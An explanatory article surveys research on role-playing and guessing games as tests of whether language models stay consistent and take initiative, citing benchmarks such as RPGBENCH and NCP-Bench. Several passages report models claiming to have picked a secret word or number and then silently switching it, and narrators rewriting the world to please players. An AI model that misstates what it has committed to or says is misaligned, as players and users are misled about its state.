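# Improvised collaborative games as a test of coherence and initiative in language models

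## What are these games, and what do they ask of a language model?

In an improvised collaborative game, several people make up a story together without knowing how it will end. Dungeons & Dragons is the best-known example. Researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed such games as a test for computer programs for about a decade, and in recent years mainly for language models, which learn to write from very large amounts of text. Each player has to remember what the others have invented so far and keep inventing more.

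### The games and the people in them

Dungeons & Dragons is a tabletop role-playing game that people play by talking, either around a table or online. Each player speaks for one character, such as a dwarf cleric or an elf wizard, and tells the others what that character tries to do. When an action could succeed or fail, the players use dice and a rulebook to determine the outcome.

One participant, the game master (the "Dungeon Master" in Dungeons & Dragons), describes the world, plays every character the other players do not, and rules on what happens. The publisher's guide for beginners, D&D Beyond's *The Basics*, splits the job into actor, director, improviser and referee. The actor plays the monsters and strangers the characters meet. The director chooses what the characters run into and keeps the game moving, while the improviser works out how the rules apply to an unexpected plan. Nearly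 all of this happens in ordinary language, which is one reason people often suggest a language model for the job, as Gallotta, Todd and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Large Language Models and Games*.

Interactive fiction needs only one person. The player types an action and a program describes the result. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) distinguishes games with a parser (a component that recognises typed commands) from games where the player picks from a list of options or clicks on links in the text. *Zork*, from 1977, has a parser. In all of these older games, an author wrote the world beforehand, and the program can't carry out a command that the author didn't anticipate. A language model can replace the author's program and describe the result of any sentence the player types, as a game master would.

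In improvised theatre, actors often start from a word that an audience member shouts out, with no dice and usually no game master. The world of the scene consists of whatever they have said and done on stage since. Improvisers call each of these contributions an "offer". For example, if one actor addresses another as "Doctor", the second actor is now playing a doctor.

### One turn, step by step

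The published rules of Dungeons & Dragons describe a simple rhythm, which Dungeons and Dragons Wiki reproduces in *Rhythm of Play (5e24)*: the game master describes a scene, the players describe what their characters do, and the game master tells them what comes of it. Most of the difficulty sits between the players' announcement and the game master's answer. A real session shows how much. Callison-Burch, Tomar and colleagues (2022), in *Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence*, annotated part of a game from the podcast *The Adventure Zone*, in which three characters escort a wagon of supplies and goblins ambush them. Clint plays a cleric named Merle, and Griffin is the game master. One turn of the fight runs like this:

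1. Clint states an action. Merle will cast a spell, sacred flame, at the nearest goblin, which will take 6 points of damage if it fails to dodge.
2. Griffin checks the action against the world state, meaning everything that is true in the fiction at that moment: places, possessions, injuries, who knows what. There has to be a goblin for Merle to aim at.
3. He checks it against the rules. Clerics can cast this spell, and the goblin gets a roll to avoid it.
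4. He settles the outcome by rolling for the goblin. The flame hits.
5. He updates the world state by lowering the goblin's health.
6. He describes the result and gives the players something to respond to. The goblin is close to death, a second one has stopped in its tracks, and what do they do next?

The dice work in much the same way outside a fight. When an action might fail, the game master picks the relevant ability and sets a difficulty, typically from 5 (very easy) to 30 (nearly impossible), according to 5thSRD's *Ability Checks*. The player rolls a twenty-sided die, adds a bonus for the character's talents, and succeeds if the total reaches the difficulty. Earlier in the same session, Griffin asked everyone to roll for perception. Two players got an 8 and a 6. The third, Travis, rolled a 20, which his bonus raised to 23, so only his character spotted two dead horses on the road ahead.

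Griffin was working from a printed adventure but did not follow it exactly. The book has four goblins in the woods and puts the horses about fifty feet away. He told the players there were three goblins and the horses were about 200 feet away. Perhaps he had cut the fourth goblin or was keeping it hidden for later. Either way, the players now had three goblins to plan around, and anything he said afterwards had to fit with what he had told them.

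Clint's announcement in step 1 changes nothing by itself. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026) expresses this point in symbols. Let w be the current world state and α the player's input, which is either a command or no input at all. A function ν takes both and selects a finite sequence of operations, and applying these to w in order gives the next state:

w′ = Result(w, ν(w, α))

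The player controls only α. The sequence may be empty, in which case the world doesn't change. It may also contain events the player didn't ask for, and because α can be "no input", things can happen while the player does nothing.

When a language model does the narrating, its software may handle the same steps explicitly. In an example from *Orchestrated Reality* (2026), a player walks into a tavern. The model returns a sentence about pushing open a heavy oak door, along with a proposed change to the game's records that sets the player's position to the tavern. The software makes the change only after checking that it has the right form, that this player may alter this entry, and that the rules do not call for a die roll. *PAYADOR* (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "world-update problem" for the general task of finding the new world state, given the current one and what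 a player wants to do. Older games solved this problem by allowing only the actions that a programmer had prepared, which rules out most of what people enjoy about a tabletop game, where players can try unplanned actions such as using a ladder as a bridge.

### "Yes, and"

Improvisers have a rule of thumb called "yes, and", which means accepting what your partner establishes and then adding to it. Suppose an actor opens a scene with "Careful, the boat's leaking again." A partner who answers "What boat?" rejects the only premise the scene has. A partner who answers "That's the third hole this week, Captain" accepts the boat, gives the first speaker a rank, and adds a history of damage that could suggest sabotage.

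Players have to accept each new statement and then justify it, and accepting is easier. Branch, Mirowski and Mathewson (2021) put a language model on stage as narrator with a company of improvisers. In *Collaborative Storytelling with Human Actors and AI Narrators*, they describe justification as fitting each new statement into what the scene has already established. Nothing a performer says is "wrong", but somebody then has to justify it. In their account, an audience ultimately judges a scene by how well the actors do this.

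A game master has to apply the rule with more care, because players also ask for things they cannot have. The usual solution is to accept the attempt, then use the state of the game world and the dice to determine the result. Language models have had trouble with this. Góngora and colleagues record a session from April 2024 with AI Dungeon, a commercial game in which a model narrates. The player, whose inventory held a pistol and a police badge, reached for a bazooka, and the game correctly replied that there wasn't one. When the player then wrote that the bazooka was in the right pocket of the bag, the game accepted this, contradicting its earlier reply. Góngora and colleagues attribute such errors to a bias in language models towards satisfying the player's expectations, even when that means changing the world for no reason.

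A game master can also err by giving players too little influence over the story. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) lists four requirements for an automated game master: originality, coherence, adaptability to what the players do, and following the rules. In its system, a second model vets every action before the first one narrates it. Nine experienced players tried it. Eight found the story coherent or mostly so, but six felt that their choices had little or no impact. Berlaimont and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between coherence and adaptability, since protecting the plot leaves less room for players to change it. That is plausible, but the system also passed along only a plot summary, the last three phases of play and some notes tied to places on the map, and a better memory might have improved both coherence and the players' influence. The models were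 also small or old by late 2026 standards (Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini among them).

### The locked cellar

An invented example helps show what can go wrong. A language model is the game master, and a person plays Ines, a burglar who has taken a room at a country inn.

In the first turn, Ines creeps down the back stairs and tries the cellar door. The model replies that it is locked, and that the innkeeper, who has come down behind her, swears the only key was on its hook at supper. In the second turn, Ines searches the kitchen around the hook. The model answers that there is no key, but there is a drop of green candle wax on the floor, still soft. This is decent play so far, because each reply accepts what Ines does and adds something she can use.

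In the third turn, the player writes that Ines goes back down and opens the cellar door. The model replies that the door swings open, letting out cold air and a smell of apples. In the fourth turn, the player writes that Ines steps inside and looks around. The model replies, "She is standing in a dark cellar. What does she do now?"

The third reply lacks **coherence**, the agreement of each new turn with the world state, the rules and the characters established so far. The door was locked, the key was missing, and Ines had not touched the lock. Coherence allows any change to the world that something in the story causes, so the door could still have opened. Ines could have picked the lock with a good enough roll, or the thief could have unlocked it while she was in the kitchen, as long as the model then let her find the key in the keyhole.

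The fourth reply doesn't contradict anything, but it fails on initiative. **Initiative** means moving the play forward unprompted, by acting on a goal, adding something new or forcing a decision. Ines has just walked into the room that the whole scene was about, and the model describes an empty room when it could have used the thief, the stolen key or the trail of wax. Griffin also ended his turn by asking the players what they would do next, but he had first given them a dying goblin and a hesitating one. The model could have added a stub of green candle on the bottom step, or the sound of the door locking behind her. Adding a dragon would also have shown initiative, but it would have made the scene less coherent because nothing had led up to it.

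Players can fail in the same two ways. A model playing Ines might use a key she never found, or it might only look around each room and wait for the game master to make something happen.

"Initiative" has a different meaning in the rules of Dungeons & Dragons, where it is the die roll that sets the order of turns in a fight, as in KDLA's *5th Edition Player Reference*, a rules sheet from Kentucky's state library agency.

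A locked door that opens without a key is a realistic error. When Góngora and colleagues tested their own system, which ran on one of Google's Gemini models, they put the player in a cellar with a locked door, and the model let the player walk through to the kitchen without the key.

### Where the idea came from

In *Improvisational Computational Storytelling in Open Worlds*, Martin, Harrison and Riedl (2016) proposed improvised storytelling as a grand challenge for AI. Their goal was a program that could "sensibly co-create a story" with people, in a world that can be in any state and where characters can do anything language can express. They sketched two designs. One compared each line a person typed with a graph of expected events, such as the usual stages of a bank robbery, and tried to repair the plot when the person departed from those events. The other replaced the graph with a neural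 network trained on stories.

In spring 2019 Nick Walton, a Brigham Young University undergraduate who had started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers, used OpenAI's GPT-2 as a dungeon master at a hackathon. The first AI Dungeon offered a menu of often nonsensical options and drew a few thousand players. That December he released a second version, which used a GPT-2 more than ten times larger and let players type whatever they wanted. The article *2019* in 50 Years of Text Games reports 100,000 players within a week and more than a million by February 2020.

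AI Dungeon 2 kept no record of the world. According to *Here Be Dragons*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, the game fed the model only the opening description and the previous ten prompts with each new input. Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, observed that it occasionally lost track of a situation over several turns. The game also readily granted players' requests. In one session, roadside bandits handed over their sword because the player's character asked for it.

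Callison-Burch and colleagues turned the game into a research task in 2022. They grouped the abilities a program would need under three headings. The first is language generation, which covers conversation among several people, description and storytelling. The second is language understanding, which includes keeping track of the state of the game and reasoning about it. The third is planning, mostly for battles, where the game is most like chess.

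Callison-Burch and colleagues used games that people had played on the D&D Beyond forum by taking turns to post their moves. The collection holds 896 campaigns with 815,106 turns, 58 million words and 532,270 dice rolls. An average campaign has eight players and runs to about 65,000 words, the length of a short novel. A workshop version of the paper explains that they had first gathered transcripts of over 32,000 podcast episodes, but concentrated on the forum because speech recognition garbled words and mixed up the speakers. The posts did not include a clean record of the game state, so they extracted one with simple rules, such as assuming that a player's character belonged to the class the player mentioned most often. They filled gaps with a small neural network, and the resulting labels contain errors.

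Callison-Burch and colleagues then trained LaMDA, a Google model long since superseded, on these games and gave it two tasks. The first was to write the next post given the previous seven. Six raters, five of whom had played such games, judged that the model's posts made sense 90% of the time, compared with 92% for the posts people had actually written. They rated the model's posts 3.9 out of 10 for interest, and the human players' posts only 4.2.

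The model did much worse at its second job, tracking the game state. It got individual facts right 82% of the time, compared with 73% for always guessing the most common answer. It did worse than that guess on whether the characters were in combat, and it got the whole state right in only 58% of cases. A model could evidently write a believable next post without reliably understanding the situation. The raters would have had trouble noticing, since they too saw only the last seven turns. The model could have had a character swing an axe she had lost twenty posts earlier without being marked down for it. Nobody played with the model, either. Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that an interactive study is needed to show how well an AI can play alongside people.

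## What can play reveal that a fixed set of questions cannot?

Most tests of language models are static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The model answers each question independently, so a mistake on question 12 has no effect on question 13. Such tests are cheap to run and easy to mark, so anyone who proposes hours of Dungeons & Dragons instead needs a good reason. The argument for play has four parts, and the example of Ines at the country inn can illustrate them all.

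Play can reveal whether a model stays consistent with details it invented itself. Once it has made up a locked cellar door and a missing key, for example, its later turns have to fit both. No test author could write an answer key for this in advance, because the facts don't exist until the model produces them.

No one can foresee the other player's moves either. Ines searched the kitchen, but she could have bribed the innkeeper or set fire to the stairs, and the model would have had to respond to that instead.

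Play can reveal whether a model takes initiative because, unlike a benchmark question, it doesn't set the model's next task. When Ines stepped into the cellar, nobody asked for the thief to appear, and a model that does only what the last message requires would describe an empty room.

Finally, many replies are acceptable, but the earlier turns rule out many others. When Ines went back, the cellar door could have been locked or already ajar, but it could not simply swing open. A test with one right answer would mark most good replies wrong, and a creative-writing test that scored each passage alone would have accepted the door swinging open.

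The best evidence concerns how a model handles details it has invented, because researchers can test this with a simple guessing game and have a program check the answers.

### Thinking of an object

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) considers a game in which a chatbot is supposed to choose the object. The chatbot will say it has thought of something, but according to the paper it has not settled on any object. It makes up each answer to fit the previous ones, and the set of objects it could still name shrinks as the game goes on.

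They describe a simple way to see this. When the player gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one that fits all its answers. The player then regenerates that reply, and sometimes the model names a different object that fits just as well. This could not happen if the model had picked the first object at the start.

Without the regenerated reply, the player couldn't tell whether the host had chosen an object. Suppose the object can be a cherry, a banana, a lemon or a brick. An honest host picks one at random and keeps it. A host with no object answers each question at random, and its probability of saying yes is the fraction of the remaining objects for which yes is correct. Both hosts say yes to "Can you eat it?" with probability 3/4. After a yes, the host with no object says yes to "Is it yellow?" with probability 2/3, since two of the three remaining objects are yellow,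 so its chance of giving two yeses is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. The honest host gives two yeses if it picked the banana or the lemon, which also has probability 1/2. The other sequences of answers are equally likely under both hosts too, so the transcript gives no evidence of which host produced it.

Kocakir and Ugurdag's *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) simulated Bulls and Cows, a game in which the host picks a number with five different digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. Over 300 games each, an honest host and an ideal host with no number both lasted 5.92 guesses on average. A third host also had no number, but always gave the answer that ruled out the fewest numbers. Its games lasted 8.37 guesses, 41% longer, yet the player would have had no grounds for complaint because its answers never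 contradicted each other.

A consistency score alone can't show whether a model playing Twenty Questions has an object in mind. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) counted a game as lost only if the model's answers contradicted each other. Three Gemini 2.0 models, since superseded, avoided contradictions in 82.5% to 95.5% of games, but they could have done so without ever having an object in mind.

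In improvised play, it is often harmless for a model to commit only to staying consistent with what has already happened. Stafford points out in *"Yes, and" mode* that a good improviser does the same. Griffin may not have decided what to do with the fourth goblin when he told his players there were three. The lack of commitment matters when the game depends on a fact being settled in advance. If Ines is supposed to work out who stole the key, the green candle wax has to point to somebody. A model that chooses the thief in the last turn can still produce something that reads like a detective story, but the player never had a mystery to solve.

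### Hangman, with and without notes

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove that a model with access only to the visible conversation cannot both keep a word secret and answer faithfully to it. Let H be the conversation so far and x the player's new guess. The model draws its reply y from a probability distribution π(y | H, x). Suppose two words still fit H, and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The correct reply is yes if the secret is the word with that letter, and no otherwise. But H and x are the same in both cases, so π is too, and it can't be right for both. Writing the word into the conversation would solve this but give the secret away. The model can still produce a transcript without contradictions, as the host with no fruit shows.

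To test real models, Baldelli and colleagues had a simple program play four turns of Hangman against each one and then copied the conversation several times. In one copy, the program asked for the secret word. In each of the others, it asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. They ran the same test with the model playing a patient with a hidden illness, an exercise a medical student might use for practice.

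The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed, with Hangman first and the patient second.

| What the model could draw on | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 2 / 2 | 12 / 26 | 4 / 12 | 12 / 14 |
| Its earlier hidden reasoning as well | 94 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 94 / 16 | 98 / 82 |
| Private notes, updated when the model chose | 50 / 46 | 72 / 50 | 12 / 14 | 78 / 26 |
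| Private notes, updated every turn | 76 / 70 | 98 / 96 | 92 / 18 | 100 / 56 |

Hidden reasoning is text that many models write before answering and that users don't normally see. Many systems delete it after each turn. Keeping it took about ten times as much text as the notes, which usually stayed under 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). No model scored above 14% at Hangman with any of four existing memory systems, which were designed to look up what people said earlier, because nobody had ever said the secret word.

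So notes largely fix the problem in Hangman, provided the software makes the model keep them. They are less reliable when the model plays a patient. Qwen3 32B passed only 16% to 20% of those games with any of the three kinds of notes updated every turn. It often failed by naming its illness outright, which private notes don't prevent.

Baldelli and colleagues also tried commercial chatbots in November 2025. Gemini 3 displayed a summary of its reasoning, which showed it choosing the word GALAXY. When the player asked whether the word contained an A, Gemini answered no, and the summary now referred to JUNGLE. Both words have six letters, so the row of blanks fitted either, and the switch was visible only in the summary.

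How far this applies to current models depends on the software around them. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, the company's interface keeps earlier reasoning by default for its newer large models (Opus from version 4.5, Sonnet from version 4.6, and Claude Fable 5) but strips it for older models and the small Haiku models. Even when earlier reasoning is kept, a model's choice is preserved only if the model wrote it down. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Twenty Questions in which every reply had to include a field naming the chosen object. The researchers then made copies of the game and asked about a different remaining candidate in each one. None of the three models denied every candidate, as long as the instructions did not mention losing.

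ChatGPT Voice did much worse when Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with it on 26 November 2026. In every game it claimed to have picked a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the guessing program tried it, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were right. When asked for its number at the end, it said in one game that it had forgotten. In the other four, it gave a number that contradicted at least four of its own answers. Five games in Turkish on one account are a small sample, but there is little doubt that ChatGPT contradicted itself in them. Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest having a server draw the number and publish a coded fingerprint of it before the first guess, so that the player can check afterwards that nobody changed it.

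### What a revealed secret proves

A model that reveals a secret when asked has not necessarily chosen it beforehand. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes a thought experiment in which a model "secretly" picks a number from 1 to 10. All randomness is switched off until the final question, so every game is identical up to that point. If the revealed numbers differ between games, the model can't have chosen them earlier. Even if they match, the model may have chosen nothing earlier and may just tend to give that number when asked.

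In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was each of the ten numbers, 200 times per number. If a model has really picked a number, its ten probabilities of answering "yes" must add up to 1. For seven of the models they added up to 0, because the model denied every number every time. Models do have favourite numbers. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to the correct value, but over half of that came from saying yes to 7. All of these models are now old.

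The same caution applies to secrets that seem to change. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, interrupts Twenty Questions to ask the model for its chosen item, and the answer changes over the game. Shkolnikov objects that the request is itself new input, so the answer shows what the model favours after reading it, and there may have been no earlier choice. This also limits what the Hangman test can prove. Failing it is strong evidence that the model had no fixed word, but a model with a strong favourite could pass without having fixed a word in advance. That may be how GPT-OSS 120B scored 26% when playing a patient with nowhere to keep a secret, if the symptoms suggested one obvious illness.

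### Could a cheaper test do the same job?

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that static tests can measure the same abilities at much lower cost. Keeping a world consistent requires remembering facts and noticing when they contradict each other, and a static test can measure both directly.

Some of the evidence from games supports the sceptic. Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing its secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o finished without contradicting itself in 13.5% of 200 games, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini never did. Huang and colleagues mainly blame the lack of a stored object, but GPT-4o still succeeded in only 27.5% of games when they told it at every step what its object was and gave it the correct rankings by size and weight. Most of the failures must therefore have had another cause, probably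 ordinary mistakes in comparing things, which accumulate over 250 questions. A list of separate questions would have revealed those mistakes more quickly.

Plot-hole detection is a more ambitious static test. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) starts with old fairy tales, myths and other short stories. The researchers had a language model pick a fact from the first act of a story and rewrite the whole story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so that the ending contradicted the beginning. People checked about 300 of the results and kept 207. Adding 207 untouched stories made a test of 414. The task was to determine whether each story contained a contradiction and, if so, where.

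The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly judged whether a story contained a contradiction 76% of the time, the same as a group of nine English students who read a sample of 50 stories. Guessing would give 50%. On a second set of 200 stories, of 1,200 to 4,000 words, the best score was 61% and most models scored close to chance. More reasoning helped little in most cases. These results date from early 2025 and are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but the test is still useful because a model must track who is alive, how much time has passed and what a character is only pretending, as a game master must.

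Most of the argument for play rests on what the plot-hole test leaves out. The test tells the model to look for a contradiction, whereas a game master has to notice one while busy with something else. The story is also a finished one by someone else, so the model never has to build on its own mistakes, and no player pushes it to make one. AI Dungeon correctly refused the bazooka, then let the player pull it out of a bag one turn later. A perfect plot-hole detector would also find nothing wrong with Gemini's game of Hangman, because six blanks and no A do not contradict each other.

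Ahuja and colleagues partly tested what models write themselves. They asked several models for modern retellings of the fairy tales and had their best detector check them for plot holes. It flagged 14% of the originals, but between 27% and 53% of the retellings. Summaries had a similar problem. One left out the scene in which a dragon's brothers wake him, so the dragon chased the prince while still in his year-long sleep. The detector was wrong about a quarter of the time on the main test, so these percentages are not true error rates. Still, the gap suggests that a model's score for finding holes in other people's stories is a poor guide to how many it will put in its own.

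Static tests are best used to find out which skill is missing after a game has gone wrong. Games don't have to be expensive to run, because the opponent can be a short program, as it was in the Hangman experiment and in the number-guessing game. Open-ended games cost more because they need a person or another model to play the other side, and somebody to judge whether a surprising reply was a good one.

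## Can a model that narrates the world keep it consistent?

A narrator decides what is true in the story, so its mistakes affect everyone else. Researchers have put language models in this role since 2023, first in tests of a few turns and later in stories of up to 100 turns. In the most demanding test, the best of six models made a disqualifying mistake in the first 20 turns of more than half its stories. Newer models are probably better, but most of the evidence about them comes from single steps rather than whole stories.

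### Three small tests from 2023

Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2023), in *Skill Check*, devised three short tests for a game master. They worried that people who simply played with a chatbot would judge it by how fluent it sounded, so they designed each test to check one specific thing.

One test is whether the model rejects impossible actions. In one example, flames cover a door, and the character can hardly move their arms, so they can't take anything out of their backpack. The player takes a bucket of water out of it anyway. A good game master would object, but the model allowed the action, and the water opened a gap in the flames.

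In another test, the player asks what is in the backpack, puts something down and asks again. In one game, the player left a rope, a map and a key on the floor, but the next list of the backpack's contents still included the rope and the map. In the last test, the player walks to a nearby place and back to see whether the geography still makes sense.

The researchers ran each test five times in English and five times in Spanish, with a different scene each time, on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and an open chatbot called OpenAssistant. The models passed 21 of the 90 runs: 11 of 30 on geography, 6 of 30 on possessions and 4 of 30 on impossible actions. OpenAssistant passed one run and often failed because it wrote nonsense.

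All three chatbots are now obsolete, and five tests per language are too few to rank them, but two of the observations are less dated. ChatGPT and Bard felt like real game masters as long as the player chose one of the actions they suggested, but they had trouble when they had to improvise. They also kept adjusting the story to fit whatever the player said, as AI Dungeon did with the bazooka, so the player never felt there was a mystery to uncover.

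### A game with numbers that a program can check

Marking such tests by hand is slow and often requires judgement. *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by expressing part of the world state in numbers. Each game has variables, such as a character's skill or an ally's trust, and a list of events. Each event has one condition for starting and another for succeeding, and it changes the variables in one way if it succeeds and in another if it fails. Further conditions determine when the player has won or lost.

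In the story of the country inn, an event called "pick the lock" might require Ines to be at the cellar door. If her skill is at least 3, the event would succeed and change the door's variable from 0 (locked) to 1 (open). A program could then catch a model that starts the event "enter the cellar" while that variable is still 0.

Yu and colleagues first asked models to create such games. Each model received the Wikipedia page of a fictional character and had to build a complete game around them, for 100 characters in all. A program then explored each game from its starting values. It tried every event that could happen, recorded the resulting values, and repeated this from each new position, up to 10 million positions. A game counted as valid if every event could happen and the player could both win and lose.

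GPT-4o produced 49 valid games out of 100, DeepSeek V3 38, Gemini 2.0 Flash 33 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced one, mainly because it usually declined to write anything so long. The other models mostly got the format right, but many of their games failed on logic. The program found a way to win only 6% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's correctly formatted games. DeepSeek's games rarely contained an unreachable event, but fewer than half had a winning ending that the program could reach. A game like that may read well, and someone could play it for hours before discovering that it can't be won.

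The model was then tested on running the 125 valid games. It received the full rules, and in every round it had to list the events that started or ended, narrate what happened, offer the player three actions, and give the new value of every variable. A simulated player chose one of the three actions at random, and the game stopped after ten rounds. The program checked for two kinds of error: events that happened or turned out in ways the conditions didn't allow, and variables that didn't change as the events required.

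| Model | Rounds with no error | Events that broke a condition | Variables with a wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.5% | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.3% | 8.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.4% | 8.1% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.7% | 16.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.4% | 20.1% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.2% | 16.1% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.7% | 12.6% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% | 6.2% | 30.8% |

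Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the exception. It made the fewest mistakes about which events could happen, and another model judged its narration the most interesting of the eight, yet it got nearly a third of the variables wrong. Evidently a model can understand a situation and describe it well but still fail to track its variables accurately.

Even the best score here is low for a game master. If each round had an independent 76.5% chance of being free of errors, only about 7% of games would get through ten rounds without one (0.765¹⁰ ≈ 0.07). The true share is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in the harder games. GPT-4o did only slightly worse in longer games, getting 69.3% of rounds right over 10 rounds and 66.8% over 25. This looks more like a steady error rate than increasing trouble remembering the game. These models are all old, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current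 ones can do.

The method can also miss contradictions in the story, because the program reads only the list of events and the numbers. A model could correctly record the cellar door as locked and still describe Ines walking through it. CriticaLLM, the automated game master that Berlaimont and colleagues built, had a similar problem. Six of its nine testers reported that the narration tended not to match the map on the screen.

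### One hundred films as story worlds

In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked the story itself using NCP-Bench, a test that appeared at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. It consists of 100 story worlds based on plot summaries of films, including *Alien*, *Toy Story* and *Casino Royale*. Language models drafted the description of each world, and experts reviewed and corrected it. A run is one complete play of a story, in which one model narrates and another plays a character from the film.

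Each world comes with a fact ledger, which lists what the player's character could know to be true at the start. The average ledger has about 17 entries. In the one for *Iron Man*, Tony Stark is at a weapons demonstration in Afghanistan and hasn't begun to build any powered armour. The ledger changes as the story goes on.

There are also about 12 commitments per world, which are things the story must keep true, bring about or do in a set order. They come in three kinds:

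- An **invariant** must stay true for part of the story. Stark's captors must not find out about the armour until a certain point.
- An **ordering** requires one event to come before another. Stark's capture has to come before his surgery in captivity.
- An **achievement** is something that has to happen for the run to succeed, such as the player obtaining a piece of evidence.

Finally, a reference plot lists the film's main steps in order, 15 on average. Each step includes the event that triggers it and the lasting change it causes.

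A turn then goes as follows:

1. The player's model writes an action of up to 50 words.
2. The narrator replies in up to 150 words. It can see the current ledger, the commitments, the current step of the plot and its own earlier replies.
3. A separate model, the auditor, lists the facts that the reply has added or ended.
4. The auditor looks for three kinds of conflict. The reply may contradict the ledger, break a commitment, or ignore what the player tried to do. The narrator may block an action, but it has to acknowledge the attempt and explain the outcome.
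5. If the auditor finds a conflict, it checks again with stricter instructions. A confirmed conflict ends the run.
6. Otherwise, the software updates the ledger, the position in the plot and the status of the commitments.

A run also ends if the story meets every achievement, which counts as success, or if it reaches turn 100. The auditor was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Experts reviewed 100 of its results and disputed four.

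Gemini 2.5 Flash also played the character, with instructions to be a difficult player. It could be suspicious, impatient, absurd or anachronistic, and it looked for moves that might lead the narrator into a mistake, such as accusing someone before there was any evidence. It had access only to what the character had seen, and it couldn't step outside the story to ask about the narrator's instructions. Ma and colleagues give the example of a Stark who announces on the first turn that he is activating his armour and flying away. A narrator that describes the take-off contradicts the ledger, because there is no armour, and skips the captivity that has to come first.

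### How the six models did

After 20 turns, 42% of GPT-5.2's runs were still going, the best result of the six models. Only 3.5% of all 600 runs reached turn 100 without a conflict, and even fewer succeeded. Rows in this table can total more than 100% because one reply can contain several kinds of conflict.

| Narrator | Average turns | Runs with a fact conflict | Runs with a broken commitment | Runs that ignored the player |
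|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% |

The ranking is strange because GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, lasted more turns than four much newer models. The number of turns may partly measure caution, since a narrator that invents less has less to contradict, and GPT-5.2 moved the plot forward less than any other model.

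Fact conflicts were the most common problem for every model. In a run based on *Alien*, the ledger placed Dallas, the captain, on the bridge. The narrator then had him standing in a doorway and wrote, "He's not on the bridge. He's here, waiting," but never explained how he had got there. In a run based on *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, a raft that had come through the rapids fully inflated was suddenly flat.

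Some narrators gave away information too soon. In *Toy Story*, the narrator told Woody there was no sign of Buzz Lightyear before Woody had heard of him. In *Halloween*, Laurie called out to Michael by name before he had escaped from the sanatorium. The models' training data almost certainly covered these films, so this mistake may be less common in an original story.

Narrators also rewrote the world to cancel a player's action. In *Casino Royale*, Bond shouted and pointed out two suspects, an attendant at her counter and a driver. The narrator's reply removed both suspects and the car, leaving Bond pointing at nothing.

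The fourth type of failure was ignoring the player's action. In *From Russia with Love*, the player sent a message, and the narrator described the character deleting it unsent. Some of the failure labels are debatable. In *Predator*, the player set a ship to self-destruct in 60 seconds and activated the escape pod. The narrator replied that the self-destruct sequence was waiting for confirmation and that the pod hadn't responded. Ma and colleagues count this as a failure because the reply didn't explain either problem, but requiring confirmation for a self-destruct is a reasonable obstacle that many players would accept.

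The narrator's instructions may have caused some of these failures. They made advancing the plot the top priority, ahead of carrying out what the player claimed or attempted, while the auditor penalised replies that ignored the player. GPT-5.2 had the fewest fact conflicts and broken commitments but ignored the player most often. It may have followed its instructions more closely than the other models.

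A person can do the task, at least with one film. A human author narrated *Iron Man* against the same difficult player and completed all 13 plot steps in 19 turns. In another session, the author aimed only to avoid conflicts and reached turn 100. Five of the six models failed on this film within four turns, while GPT-5.2 lasted 73.

### Does the risk grow as the story gets longer?

Ma and colleagues write that coherence "degrades sharply over turns". The number of surviving runs does fall, but it would fall even if the risk of failure were the same at every turn. Comparing the results with what a constant risk would produce can show whether later turns are riskier.

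Let h be the chance that a run ends in a conflict on any given turn. If h never changes, the share of runs still going after t turns is (1 − h)ᵗ. GPT-5.2's result at turn 20 then gives

(1 − h)²⁰ = 0.42, so h = 1 − 0.42^(1/20) ≈ 0.042

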